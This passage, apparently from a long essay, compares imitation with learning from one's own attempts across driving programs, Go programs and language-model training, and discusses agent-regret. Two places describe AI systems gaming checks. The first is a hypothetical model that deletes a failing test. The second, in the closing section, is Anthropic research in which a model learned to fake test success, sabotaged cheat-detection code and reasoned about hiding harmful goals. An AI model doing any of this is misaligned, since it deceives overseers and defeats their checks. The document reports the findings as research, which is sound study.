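In Ortega and colleagues' sample runs of twenty rounds, a program that made this mistake found the best machine in one run out of three and mostly repeated a wrong choice in the other two. A program that learned only from the results of its choices, not from the choices themselves, mostly played the best machine by the end of all three. Three runs prove little, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of task over 2,000 rounds and many settings in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the first kind of program never moved off its first random choice, so it was right one time in five. The second kind matched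 the expert wherever the results gave any information about which machine was best.

Unlike the brake light problem, this one can't be solved with more data or a better network. Ortega and colleagues point out that it would remain even if the record contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden fact influenced them all. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". One remedy is for the program to act while an expert who can see the hidden fact tells it what he would have done. They say that learning the correct policy from recordings alone is an open problem and requires some assumptions about what the expert might have known.

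Swamy and colleagues prove that learners who practise can match such an expert's average reward in the long run, provided that events gradually reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. A slot machine meets both conditions, but a bank clerk who has watched a manager grant loans based on private knowledge of the borrowers might not be able to recover from his first bad loan.

People are less likely than these programs to mistake their own guesses for an expert's decisions, because they remember guessing. Language models are more exposed to the error, because their own earlier words and the user's arrive in the same stream of text. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering system that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has said the menu is tacos. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related fault in real models, which make more mistakes when the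 context contains their earlier mistakes and fewer when most of that history is removed. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same fault, but it disappears when a model reasons at length before answering. Nobody has shown that this fault arises from the cause Ortega and colleagues describe.

The difference between the two calculations is also small when the watcher can infer the hidden fact from the situation. A watcher who sees a colleague take an umbrella while rain runs down the window is no worse off for not having read the forecast.

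### Teachers who limit themselves to what the learner can see

Another remedy is to change the demonstrations. Developers often train a driving program to copy a simulated expert that is given the exact position and speed of every car and pedestrian, including those outside the learner's view. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) made such an expert ignore pedestrians outside the learner's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and brake near visible hazards instead of relying on precise forecasts of their movement. The expert drove no better than before, but a program trained to copy it scored 34 on a test with long routes, compared with 23 when trained to copy the original expert. On a test with short routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

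Something similar happens with language models in a task from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). A model recommends one of three flights to a user over five rounds, and must work out from the user's choices whether he cares more about, say, price or departure time. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same model. One was trained on the user's true choices, and the other on the recommendations of a program that had the same evidence about the user as the model and drew the best conclusion from it. The version trained on the program's recommendations gave the recommendation that the evidence best supported 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the user's choices did so 69 per cent of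 the time. This measure favours the version trained on the program's recommendations, since it measures agreement with that program. Still, the user knew his own preferences when he chose, and his choices didn't show the model how to reason without that knowledge.

A master who wants to be copied should therefore sometimes act as if he knew only what his apprentice knows. A doctor who recognised the disease when the patient walked in might still order the test that a student would need to diagnose it.

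### Learning from a book how to experiment

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that watchers can learn how to find causes, although much of the argument so far seems to show that they can't learn the causes themselves. They ask whether someone could become a scientist by reading about past experiments and then carry out new ones successfully. The reader doesn't need to learn from the book which causes operate in a new case if they can learn from it how to find out.

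Their first test used a system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The connections changed every time. An expert altered each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A program learned from records of the expert by behavior cloning. In every record, D had no influence on E. The researchers then let the program act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the connection, and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had worked best so far.

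In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The program learned to experiment on only those, even in combinations it had never encountered. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Given four written examples of experiments in which an object's colour or shape mattered, it could work out that texture mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

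These results don't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because here the expert starts out as ignorant as the learner. It begins with a routine that doesn't depend on how the system works, and everything it discovers is in the record. If the expert had known the connections beforehand and gone straight to the best action, the program would have learned nothing from the records about how to find those connections. A watcher therefore learns more from a laboratory notebook that includes the failed trials than from a list of successful treatments.

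The tests were also easier than most real situations. The systems were small, the expert's behaviour was close to ideal, and the program had an unlimited supply of new examples. Lampinen and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that passive learning is as beneficial as active learning. Their program still had to experiment when it was tested on a new system, and in a separate test merely observing the new system wasn't enough.

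A recent experiment with people supports this caution. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. A third tested whatever combinations they liked. Another third each watched one of these people's tests and results. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. The table shows the results for the harder rule, under which the machine worked only if all the right objects were on it together.

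| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

The watchers had the same evidence as the people they watched but used it less well. The tests suited the doubts of the person who chose them, as with the game-playing programs that trained on another program's moves, though the watchers may also have paid less attention. The third group did hardly better than the 6 per cent expected from picking at random among the 16 possible sets of objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. But results that didn't come from their own tests could have misled the third group, so the low score may be weak evidence about the value of planning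 a test.

The researchers gave the same task to six language models. GPT-5 found both the objects and the harder rule in 22 of 24 trials, a better rate than that of the people who chose their own tests (34 of 51). The weakest model succeeded once. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn a good deal about causes from scientific writing because its writers understood the causes they described. GPT-5's score fits that view, but developers also train such models on the results of their own answers, so reading may not fully explain the score.

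### What a stated reason adds

A human apprentice can ask the master why he did something. Polybius thought that a fact was of little use to readers without the reason for it, and an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations can determine which rule a program learns from the same actions. Programs watched an expert pick up objects that were unusual in colour, shape and texture all at once, so three different rules fitted the record equally well. Some programs also learned to predict a sentence that explained each choice by the object's shape, while others learned to predict a sentence about another feature. When the researchers later separated the features, each program generally chose according to the explanation it had learned to predict.

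In the brake light case, explanation may remove nearly all of the disadvantage of learning by watching. A father who says "I stopped for the pedestrian" tells his daughter in one sentence what de Haan and colleagues' program needed many runs to learn. This is another argument for docility, since the explanation helps only if she cares about his reasons as well as his example.

An explanation helps less when an action depended on hidden knowledge. A bank manager can tell her clerk that she refused a loan because the applicant's brother had warned her about the applicant's gambling. The clerk now understands that refusal, but he has no such informant for the next applicant. He also needs to learn how she finds people who will talk to her and when she trusts them. She can describe this or let him watch her do it, as Lampinen and colleagues' program watched experiments, though she may have promised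 to keep some of it secret.

The explanations in these experiments were also always correct, but a human teacher's may not be. Aristotle advised listening to the unproved sayings of experienced people because they see correctly, which suggests that they can't always say why. Other teachers may give a reason that flatters them. If KC and colleagues are right that surgeons blame their own failures on circumstances, a trainee who asks why a patient died may be told it was bad luck when the real cause was a slow decision. A trainee who has started to operate can compare the explanation with his own results.

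The watchers in Samiei and colleagues' experiment never heard why anyone had chosen a test, so it is unclear how much an explanation would have narrowed the gap between them and the doers. A remark such as "I'm taking the second object off to see if the others work without it" might have helped them a good deal. But the tests would still have addressed the other person's doubts, so a watcher who suspected the fourth object would have had to wait for someone else to think of testing it.

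## Go programs and language models trained on their own attempts

A program that plays a board game against itself can test any move it is unsure about. Go, in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory, is the best-known example of how much this can help. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI research company, built several Go programs. The early ones began by learning from human games, and the last used none.

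### From human games to self-play

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It learned first by watching and then by playing. According to DeepMind (2017), the early versions first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. One neural network learned to predict the human players' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict the winners of games the program played against itself.

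AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, it spent about 0.4 seconds searching through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network's first guesses about good moves and the likely winner. Training then reduced this quantity for each position:

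(*z* − *v*)² − sum over moves of π × log *p*

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. π is the probability the search gave each move, and *p* is the probability the network gave it before the search. The formula omits a further term that keeps the network's weights small. The first term trains the network to predict results. The second trains it to predict the search's probabilities without searching, and the better predictions improve the next search.

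The second part is the same logarithmic penalty that behavior cloning uses, with the search in place of the expert. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates a better player, but that player is its own network combined with search. The method resembles DAgger because the learner's own play produces the positions and a stronger player supplies the moves to imitate.

The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, used the same learning method but had started from human games.

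These scores exaggerate the benefit of training without human games. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the program that beat Lee. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a 1,200-point lead should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the design alone might explain most of the 100–0 result. Master had the newer design too, but it also used hand-designed information about the board, so that match didn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games either.

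Silver and colleagues made a better comparison by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict moves in amateurs' games. On professional games, this human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves and AlphaGo Zero's predicted 49.0 per cent. Yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. According to their table, it also forecast the winners of professional games with less error (0.177 against 0.207), though they write the opposite in their text. Predicting what experts will do is therefore different from playing well, as the brake light example also suggests. But the human-trained network might have played better if it had learned from professionals.

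AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then played new ones more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early and a teacher can explain in a few minutes.

AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules. Its search could work out exactly which position would follow any series of moves, and the final score clearly showed who had won. Every game began on an empty board, so losing did no lasting harm. Self-play also provided an equally matched opponent. When two players move at random, one of them still wins, so the program learned something even from its first games.

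Practical life offers little of this repetition or clear feedback. A person who played five games of Go a day for seventy years would finish about 128,000, and would need 38 such lifetimes to play 4.9 million. Nobody can negotiate the same treaty twice from the same starting position, and historians may still disagree about who gained from it.

### How language models learn from text and from their own answers

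A language model is also a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a series of decisions. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the result is the text with that token added. The result is as predictable as that of placing a stone on a Go board. But writing usually has no equivalent of winning, so developers need another way to score what the model writes.

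Pretraining is a form of behavior cloning in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, mostly written by people. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same method to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers.

During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of an example, even where it would have written something different. In use, it continues from its own earlier words, which causes distribution shift. For example, the model might drop a minus sign while solving an equation. The worked solutions it trained on rarely contain such mistakes, so it has had little practice at noticing and correcting them. It may keep the wrong sign for ten more lines, even if every later step is otherwise correct.

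Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has written itself. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with the known one, and in programming it can run the code. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) set out the difference between the two methods in *RL's Razor*. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, training tries to increase:

fine-tuning: log π(*y* given *x*), for answers from the examples

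reinforcement learning: *A* × log π(*y* given *x*), for answers from the model

Here π is the probability the model gives to the answer, and *A* measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question. In a simple version, *A* is the score minus the average score. If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

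In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model, and it can do so by watching or by acting. In the ordinary form, the student only watches, because it trains on answers the teacher wrote. In another form, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to choose it at that point. This is close to DAgger, because the student has to continue from its own earlier words and a better writer grades the result. The student also gets much more information than it would from a single mark at the end. The student who dropped the minus sign would get a bad grade on the line with the mistake. But the teacher's grades on later lines might be less useful, since the teacher would rarely have reached those lines itself.

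### New rules and unfamiliar streets

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, a model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", then had to use relative directions such as "left" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule.

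Both methods started from the same model, which already had some fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the share of card hands solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

| Task under the new rule | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
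| Cards, shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

After training on routes in New York, the models also had to find their way in other cities, which looked different. Reinforcement learning raised the share of routes completed from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1 per cent.

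The title is stronger than the card game results support, since a model that solves 15 per cent of hands hasn't learned arithmetic very generally. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is also too large to be a loss of spatial knowledge alone. The fine-tuned model had probably formed such a strong habit of answering "north" that it kept doing so when told to say "left". That is still a serious fault, like that of a clerk who keeps applying last year's rule because he has always copied it.

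Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, also let the model try again after a checking program reported what was wrong with its answer. In the card game, the gain under the new rule was 0.5 percentage points with one attempt and 6 points with ten. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from correction rather than from acting alone.

Imitation was necessary too. When Chu and colleagues left out the initial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning failed every time, because the model's output rambled and the checking program could find no answer to score. It also failed when they started from a model with too much fine-tuning, which kept following the old rule regardless. They note that other developers found the initial fine-tuning unnecessary with a different model. How much a learner gains from practice seems to depend on how much it has copied beforehand, and copying too much can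 be as bad as copying too little.

Better examples might close some of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering the examples so that fine-tuned models generalize better. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

### Practising against one's own judgment

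When a program checks a model's answers, the model gets new information about which ones are right. But reinforcement learning also helps when there is no new information, which is harder to explain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates this for training on human preferences.

Developers can train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They can also use those choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then use it to score the language model's own attempts during training. The second method often works better, even though the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons and the language model's attempts add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two methods should lead to the same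 result.

They tested the methods on writing summaries, using the same starting model, comparisons and training procedure for each. For the indirect method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results, and the indirect method won clearly. In a further test with different amounts of data, its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

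Nearly tripling the number of texts the model practised on made almost no difference, so having more examples didn't explain the lead. Swamy and colleagues think the lead arises because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The comparisons are enough to teach a fairly simple judge, but not to teach writing directly. Through practice, the learner then finds a way of writing that scores well with the judge, so it doesn't have to consider the other ways that would also fit the comparisons.

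If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When the researchers asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, practice improved the results by at most about one percentage point. When they instead scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a particular human summary, practice didn't help at all. A judge can't work out that score without knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out.

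Both results fit this explanation, although a two-word summary may also leave little room for improvement. The experiments used fairly small models and one type of task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the five others they considered.

If they are right, a learner can get its standard of judgment by watching and still need practice to meet that standard. A lyre pupil who has listened to good players for years can hear that his own playing is bad, and can improve by practicing alone without learning anything new about what good playing sounds like. This gap between judging and performing is perhaps the closest machine parallel to Aquinas's distinction between judgment and command, though the program's difficulty is producing a good answer, whereas Aquinas's man already knows what to do and fails to do it. Practice of this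 kind is also limited by the learner's judgment, so a pupil with a poor ear would reinforce his own mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt that practice helps language models for the same reason it helps racing karts. A kart can steer back to the middle of the track, but a language model can't erase a word it has written. It can still write that an earlier step was wrong and start again. Sun and van der Schaar report that models can learn this sort of self-reflection through reinforcement learning. The doubt is therefore more convincing for a short summary than for a long calculation.

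### What a model forgets while it learns

Learning a new task can make a model worse at tasks it could already do. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions by each method, because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings. Then they tested these versions on unrelated tasks that the original models could do.

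The models' older abilities hardly changed as they learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but declined when they learned it through fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small improvement came with a large loss of older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model from its earlier behaviour on the new task. They measure the distance as

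average over questions of: sum over answers of π₀ × log(π₀ / π)

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gave to an answer before and after training. The distance is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the model now almost never gives answers it used to give often.

They studied this in a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The new task was to say whether a digit was even or odd, and the network could answer with any digit of the right kind, so any even digit was correct for an even one. Suppose the network is shown an 8 and answers "8" half the time, "6" a fifth of the time and almost always "3" otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards the first two answers, so it mostly removes the third. But a set of training examples might label every even digit "4", which is also correct. The network then has to learn an answer it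 almost never gave, and this larger change makes it worse at recognising clothes than reinforcement learning does.

The distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 per cent in the language models. It predicted forgetting in the same way whichever method had produced the change.

Two further tests matter more for the comparison between doing and watching. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a fresh model on answers written by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and its learning and forgetting roughly matched that model's. In both tests the learner only watched, and it avoided the damage because the examples were close to its existing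 behaviour.

Acting is therefore a convenient way to get examples close to what the learner already does, but a teacher who knows the learner well could choose such examples instead. An experienced nurse who calms angry patients by joking might show a nervous colleague how a quiet person would calm them. The second test has a limit, though, because another model had to practise first to produce the examples.

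Learning from failures seems to matter less for preserving a model's knowledge than training on its own answers. Another group had suggested that reinforcement learning preserves knowledge because it also trains on failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's own answers and whether they pushed it away from bad ones. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, even when they learned only from their successes.

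### Results without a reward

Many tasks have no reliable score, and the model may have to act many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes a method between imitation and reinforcement learning for language agents. These are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, for instance by calling other software. The agent starts with an expert's demonstrations. It then tries its own actions in the situations the expert met and records what happens, but nobody scores the results.

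The agent can use these records to learn to predict what will follow an action, which teaches it how its surroundings respond. It can also compare the result of its own action with the result of the expert's, explain in writing why the expert's was better, and train on the explanation. Both methods did better than imitation alone in every setting tested and with models of different sizes. The agents misused tools less often and did things in a better order. Writing explanations often helped more when the original mistakes were mistakes of logic.

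Reinforcement learning normally combines finding out what an action leads to with receiving a reward for it. Here the agent benefited from seeing what its actions led to, without receiving a reward. Unlike a learner in DAgger, it learned from its own actions and their results. An apprentice cook who adds the salt too early and sees the beans stay hard likewise learns something, even if nobody tastes the dish.

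The agent still needs the expert, because a result by itself doesn't show whether it is good. An error message from a booking website may explain what went wrong. But if the agent books the wrong hotel, the website will confirm the booking just as it would have confirmed the right one.

### Whether practice adds new abilities

None of these comparisons shows whether a model that practises learns to do anything it couldn't do before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that it mostly doesn't. The study examined models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used.

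This is easy to miss if each model gets only one attempt. Suppose that the original model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and the trained model 60 per cent. The trained model looks far more able, but the original has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Now suppose that the original solves another problem 2 per cent of the time, and the trained model never solves it because training favours a style of reasoning that doesn't work there. The original has an 87 per cent chance of solving it in 100 attempts, and the trained model has none. The study reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows in this way as training continues.

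This is plausible because a model that never gets a question right has no success to learn from, so reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what it can already do occasionally. The study found that distillation, by contrast, can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher. This evidence suggests that learners can gain new abilities by watching, while practice makes them more reliable at what they can already do.

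AlphaGo Zero shows that practice can produce new abilities, since it started from random moves and found strategies that no human had used. But it had a search that improved on its first guesses at every move, and because it played against itself, it won some games even when it was bad. A language model facing one very hard problem has no similar series of easier opponents.

Developers can try to build one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the earlier study in its title, using almost the same words. A curriculum arranges training so that the learner meets tasks in a helpful order. In principle this could get round the difficulty, because a model that has become reliable at easier problems may then sometimes solve harder ones, and training can strengthen those successes. The earlier study compared only six training methods, all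 available by early 2025, and concluded that they were far from making full use of what the original models could do. It doesn't show that better methods will meet the same limit.

Even if practice only made existing abilities dependable, it would matter a great deal for prudence, which Aquinas treats as a habit. A man who keeps his temper in one argument out of twenty is capable of keeping it, but nobody would call him prudent until he does so most of the time. He also can't repeat the same conversation a hundred times to get it right once.

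### Silver and Sutton's prediction

Silver and Sutton predict an era of experience, in which the data that programs generate themselves will eventually exceed human data many times over. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong program, and that progress from imitation is slowing. They also argue that human records can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A program that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world.

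Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, while a computer system checked each step.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on a human expert's opinion of an action before anyone knows its results. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. If the expert doesn't appreciate an unusual recipe, the program will never learn that it works. They therefore want rewards that come from results, such as exam marks for a program that teaches, or heart rate and hours of sleep for one that gives health advice.

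The evidence on language models supports a weaker version of Silver and Sutton's thesis. Practice often improved on imitation, but it usually began with a model that had learned from human text, and in Chu and colleagues' experiments it failed without enough imitation first. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton can accept this, because they say that programs will learn mostly from experience, and they add in a note that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. For example, a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. Counting examples is a poor way to compare experience with human data. AlphaProof generated a thousand times as many proofs as it received, but it may still have needed the 100,000 human proofs it started with.

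Part of the disagreement may be about what AI research is for. Physics World reports that Silver said in a Heidelberg talk that giving a program human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Someone who wants a good medical assistant may not mind if it learned mostly from textbooks.

A second objection concerns what to reward, since no single measurement captures a good education or a healthy life. Silver and Sutton recognise this and suggest a reward that combines several measurements according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post that accepts their main prediction, replies that misleading feedback could make such a reward worse. For example, a student may be most satisfied with the tutor who sets the easiest exercises.

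Silver and Sutton's examples also differ greatly in how quickly results arrive. A computer can check a proof at once and let the program try again, but a cake takes an hour. They also mention a program that would try to reduce global warming and receive rewards based on measured carbon dioxide. It would wait years to learn the effect of a policy, and by then many other things would have changed the measurement. It couldn't go back and try a different policy on the same atmosphere. A simulator could speed this up, but only to the extent that someone already understood how the climate and governments would respond. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs that learned by reinforcement in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world, but they expect newer methods to make this possible. For decisions such as whether to go to war, the results are at least as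 slow and as hard to interpret as those of a climate policy.

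## Whether reinforcement learning amounts to acting and bearing consequences

Silver and Sutton want programs to learn by acting. When people act, they normally choose what to do, do it, deal with the situations it creates and bear the consequences. A model trained by reinforcement learning clearly does some of these things, but philosophers and theologians disagree about whether it does the others.

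### What a model does when it learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model faces situations that its own actions have created. When a language model edits a program and runs it, the error message results from its own edit, and the model has to continue from there. It also carries out its actions itself, if developers have connected it to the software it needs, whereas a model that only advises someone to sell a house leaves the sale to that person.

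It is harder to say whether the model chooses. A policy gives each possible action a probability, and the computer usually picks one using a random number. A man who tosses a coin to decide between two jobs has arguably avoided choosing, but chance matters little when a model gives one action a probability of 99 per cent. Aristotle defines choice as desire shaped by deliberation. Models that reason in writing before they answer do something that at least resembles deliberation, since they compare options and sometimes reject their first idea. Desire is more doubtful. Training gives a model a tendency towards whatever earned a reward, but a tendency doesn't require desire, since a river tends towards the sea without wanting to reach it.

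Command raises a similar doubt. A simple program can't select the right action and then fail to take it, but a language model could write that it ought to leave a failing test alone and then delete the test. This looks like Aquinas's case of someone who judges well and fails to command, though the same policy produced both the sentence and the deletion, and the sentence may reveal little about why the model deleted the test.

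The model's relation to consequences is less like a person's. A language model usually doesn't receive its reward as input; the reward is only used to calculate how to adjust the network. The result therefore changes the model, but it is unclear whether the model loses anything. Someone who invests badly, by contrast, is poorer whether or not he changes his habits.

A single adjustment also doesn't depend on which model acted. If developers copied the model just before the adjustment and gave the copy the same record of the action and the same reward or penalty, the copy would change in the same way, although it hadn't taken the action itself. Acting still matters over a long training run, because the model's later attempts reflect its own mistakes.

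### The lorry driver and his passenger

In the essay "Moral Luck", reproduced by Information Philosopher, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child while a passenger in the cab watches. Both may wish it hadn't happened, but only the driver can regret having done it, a feeling Williams calls agent-regret. The passenger comes close to it only if he thinks he might have prevented the accident, for instance by shouting, and then he too is thinking as an agent.

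The driver and the passenger have nearly the same information, as the two kittens on the roundabout had nearly the same view. But their relations to the event differ, and Williams thinks this shows in what the driver does next. The driver may try to make some kind of amends to the family, although nothing could compensate them. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would have some doubts about him if he accepted this too easily.

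Williams suggests a test for cases in which someone accepts that he should pay for harm he has caused. If learning that an insurer had paid the victim would settle his unease, he was concerned with who should pay and not with having caused the harm. A penalty in reinforcement learning resembles such a payment. It can change a copy of the model that never acted, much as someone else can pay a driver's insurance premium, but nobody can take over the driver's regret at having caused harm.

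A reward also usually scores results, but a person can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, imagines a member of a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die at the hands of the state. The rifleman doesn't regret the execution, but he regrets that he killed the man. Firing squads often include one gun with a blank, so that each member can tell himself that he didn't fire a fatal shot. Wojtowicz points out that this practice makes sense only if the riflemen might regret their own part. A score for the execution would be the same whoever fired. If developers added a penalty for taking part, the model would learn not to, but this wouldn't show that it regretted anything.

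If bearing an outcome means being able to feel agent-regret about it, then receiving a reward isn't enough. Nobody has shown that a language model feels agent-regret, and a model's apology isn't good evidence that it does, since the model has learned from many human apologies.

### Whether regret improves judgment

A critic can accept all this and still deny that better judgment requires regret. The critic could cite Williams, who says that when a person has deliberated badly, his regret takes the form of a resolution to think better next time. If he deliberated well and things still went wrong, he may find nothing to learn. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, specifies that the driver was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. Such a driver has no mistake to correct. If he concluded that he should never again drive past a school, the accident would have made his judgment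 worse.

Training on results does not account for this. The table compares what a reflective person should change after one decision with what a model learns from that attempt alone when the reward is based on the result.

| Decision and result | What the person should change | What the reward teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision, good result | Nothing | Do this more often |
| Good decision, bad result | Nothing | Do this less often |
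| Bad decision, good result | How he decides | Do this more often |
| Bad decision, bad result | How he decides | Do this less often |

Repetition can correct for misleading cases. Suppose a careful way of overtaking leads to a crash once in 100 attempts and a careless way five times in 100, and a program tries the two in pairs. When only one attempt in a pair ends in a crash, it will be the careful one about one time in six (0.0095 against 0.0495). Over thousands of pairs, the program will learn to prefer the careful way. A person who meets only one such pair may learn the opposite, especially since people tend to give their own results too much weight.

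Regret might still help in advance. Someone who knows that he would be haunted by killing a child has an extra reason to check his mirrors, but affection for children or fear of prison would also give him one. A better defence of agent-regret is that it is a sign of right desire, on which prudence depends, rather than a source of information. When the driver is too easily consoled, the friends suspect that he doesn't care enough about the child, not that he has missed a lesson about driving.

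Some decisions also happen only once. Williams imagines the painter Gauguin leaving his family in the hope of becoming a great artist. Whether he succeeds will affect the standpoint from which he later judges the decision, because success would give his life much of its meaning. Williams says people in this position learn from the outcome, but not in the way they learn from one of a series of similar decisions. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024) examines what purpose attitudes towards past actions serve, since nobody can repeat those actions. Reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent, because it depends on averaging over many attempts. But it doesn't follow that regret would make Gauguin a better judge of anything, since he won't face the same decision again.

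### Learning to cheat

A learner will improve from its results only if those results measure the right thing, whether or not it can regret them. The simulated cars in Tartu learned from their own results to avoid red lights by driving in the oncoming lane. This kind of reward hacking raises the question of whether a program that learns to cheat at one task will behave worse in others.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through further training on documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that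 meant success, so that the grader passed code that didn't work.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests of behaviour unrelated to the rewards. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked what its goals were, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful goals behind an acceptable answer. They had trained it to do neither. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it could act.

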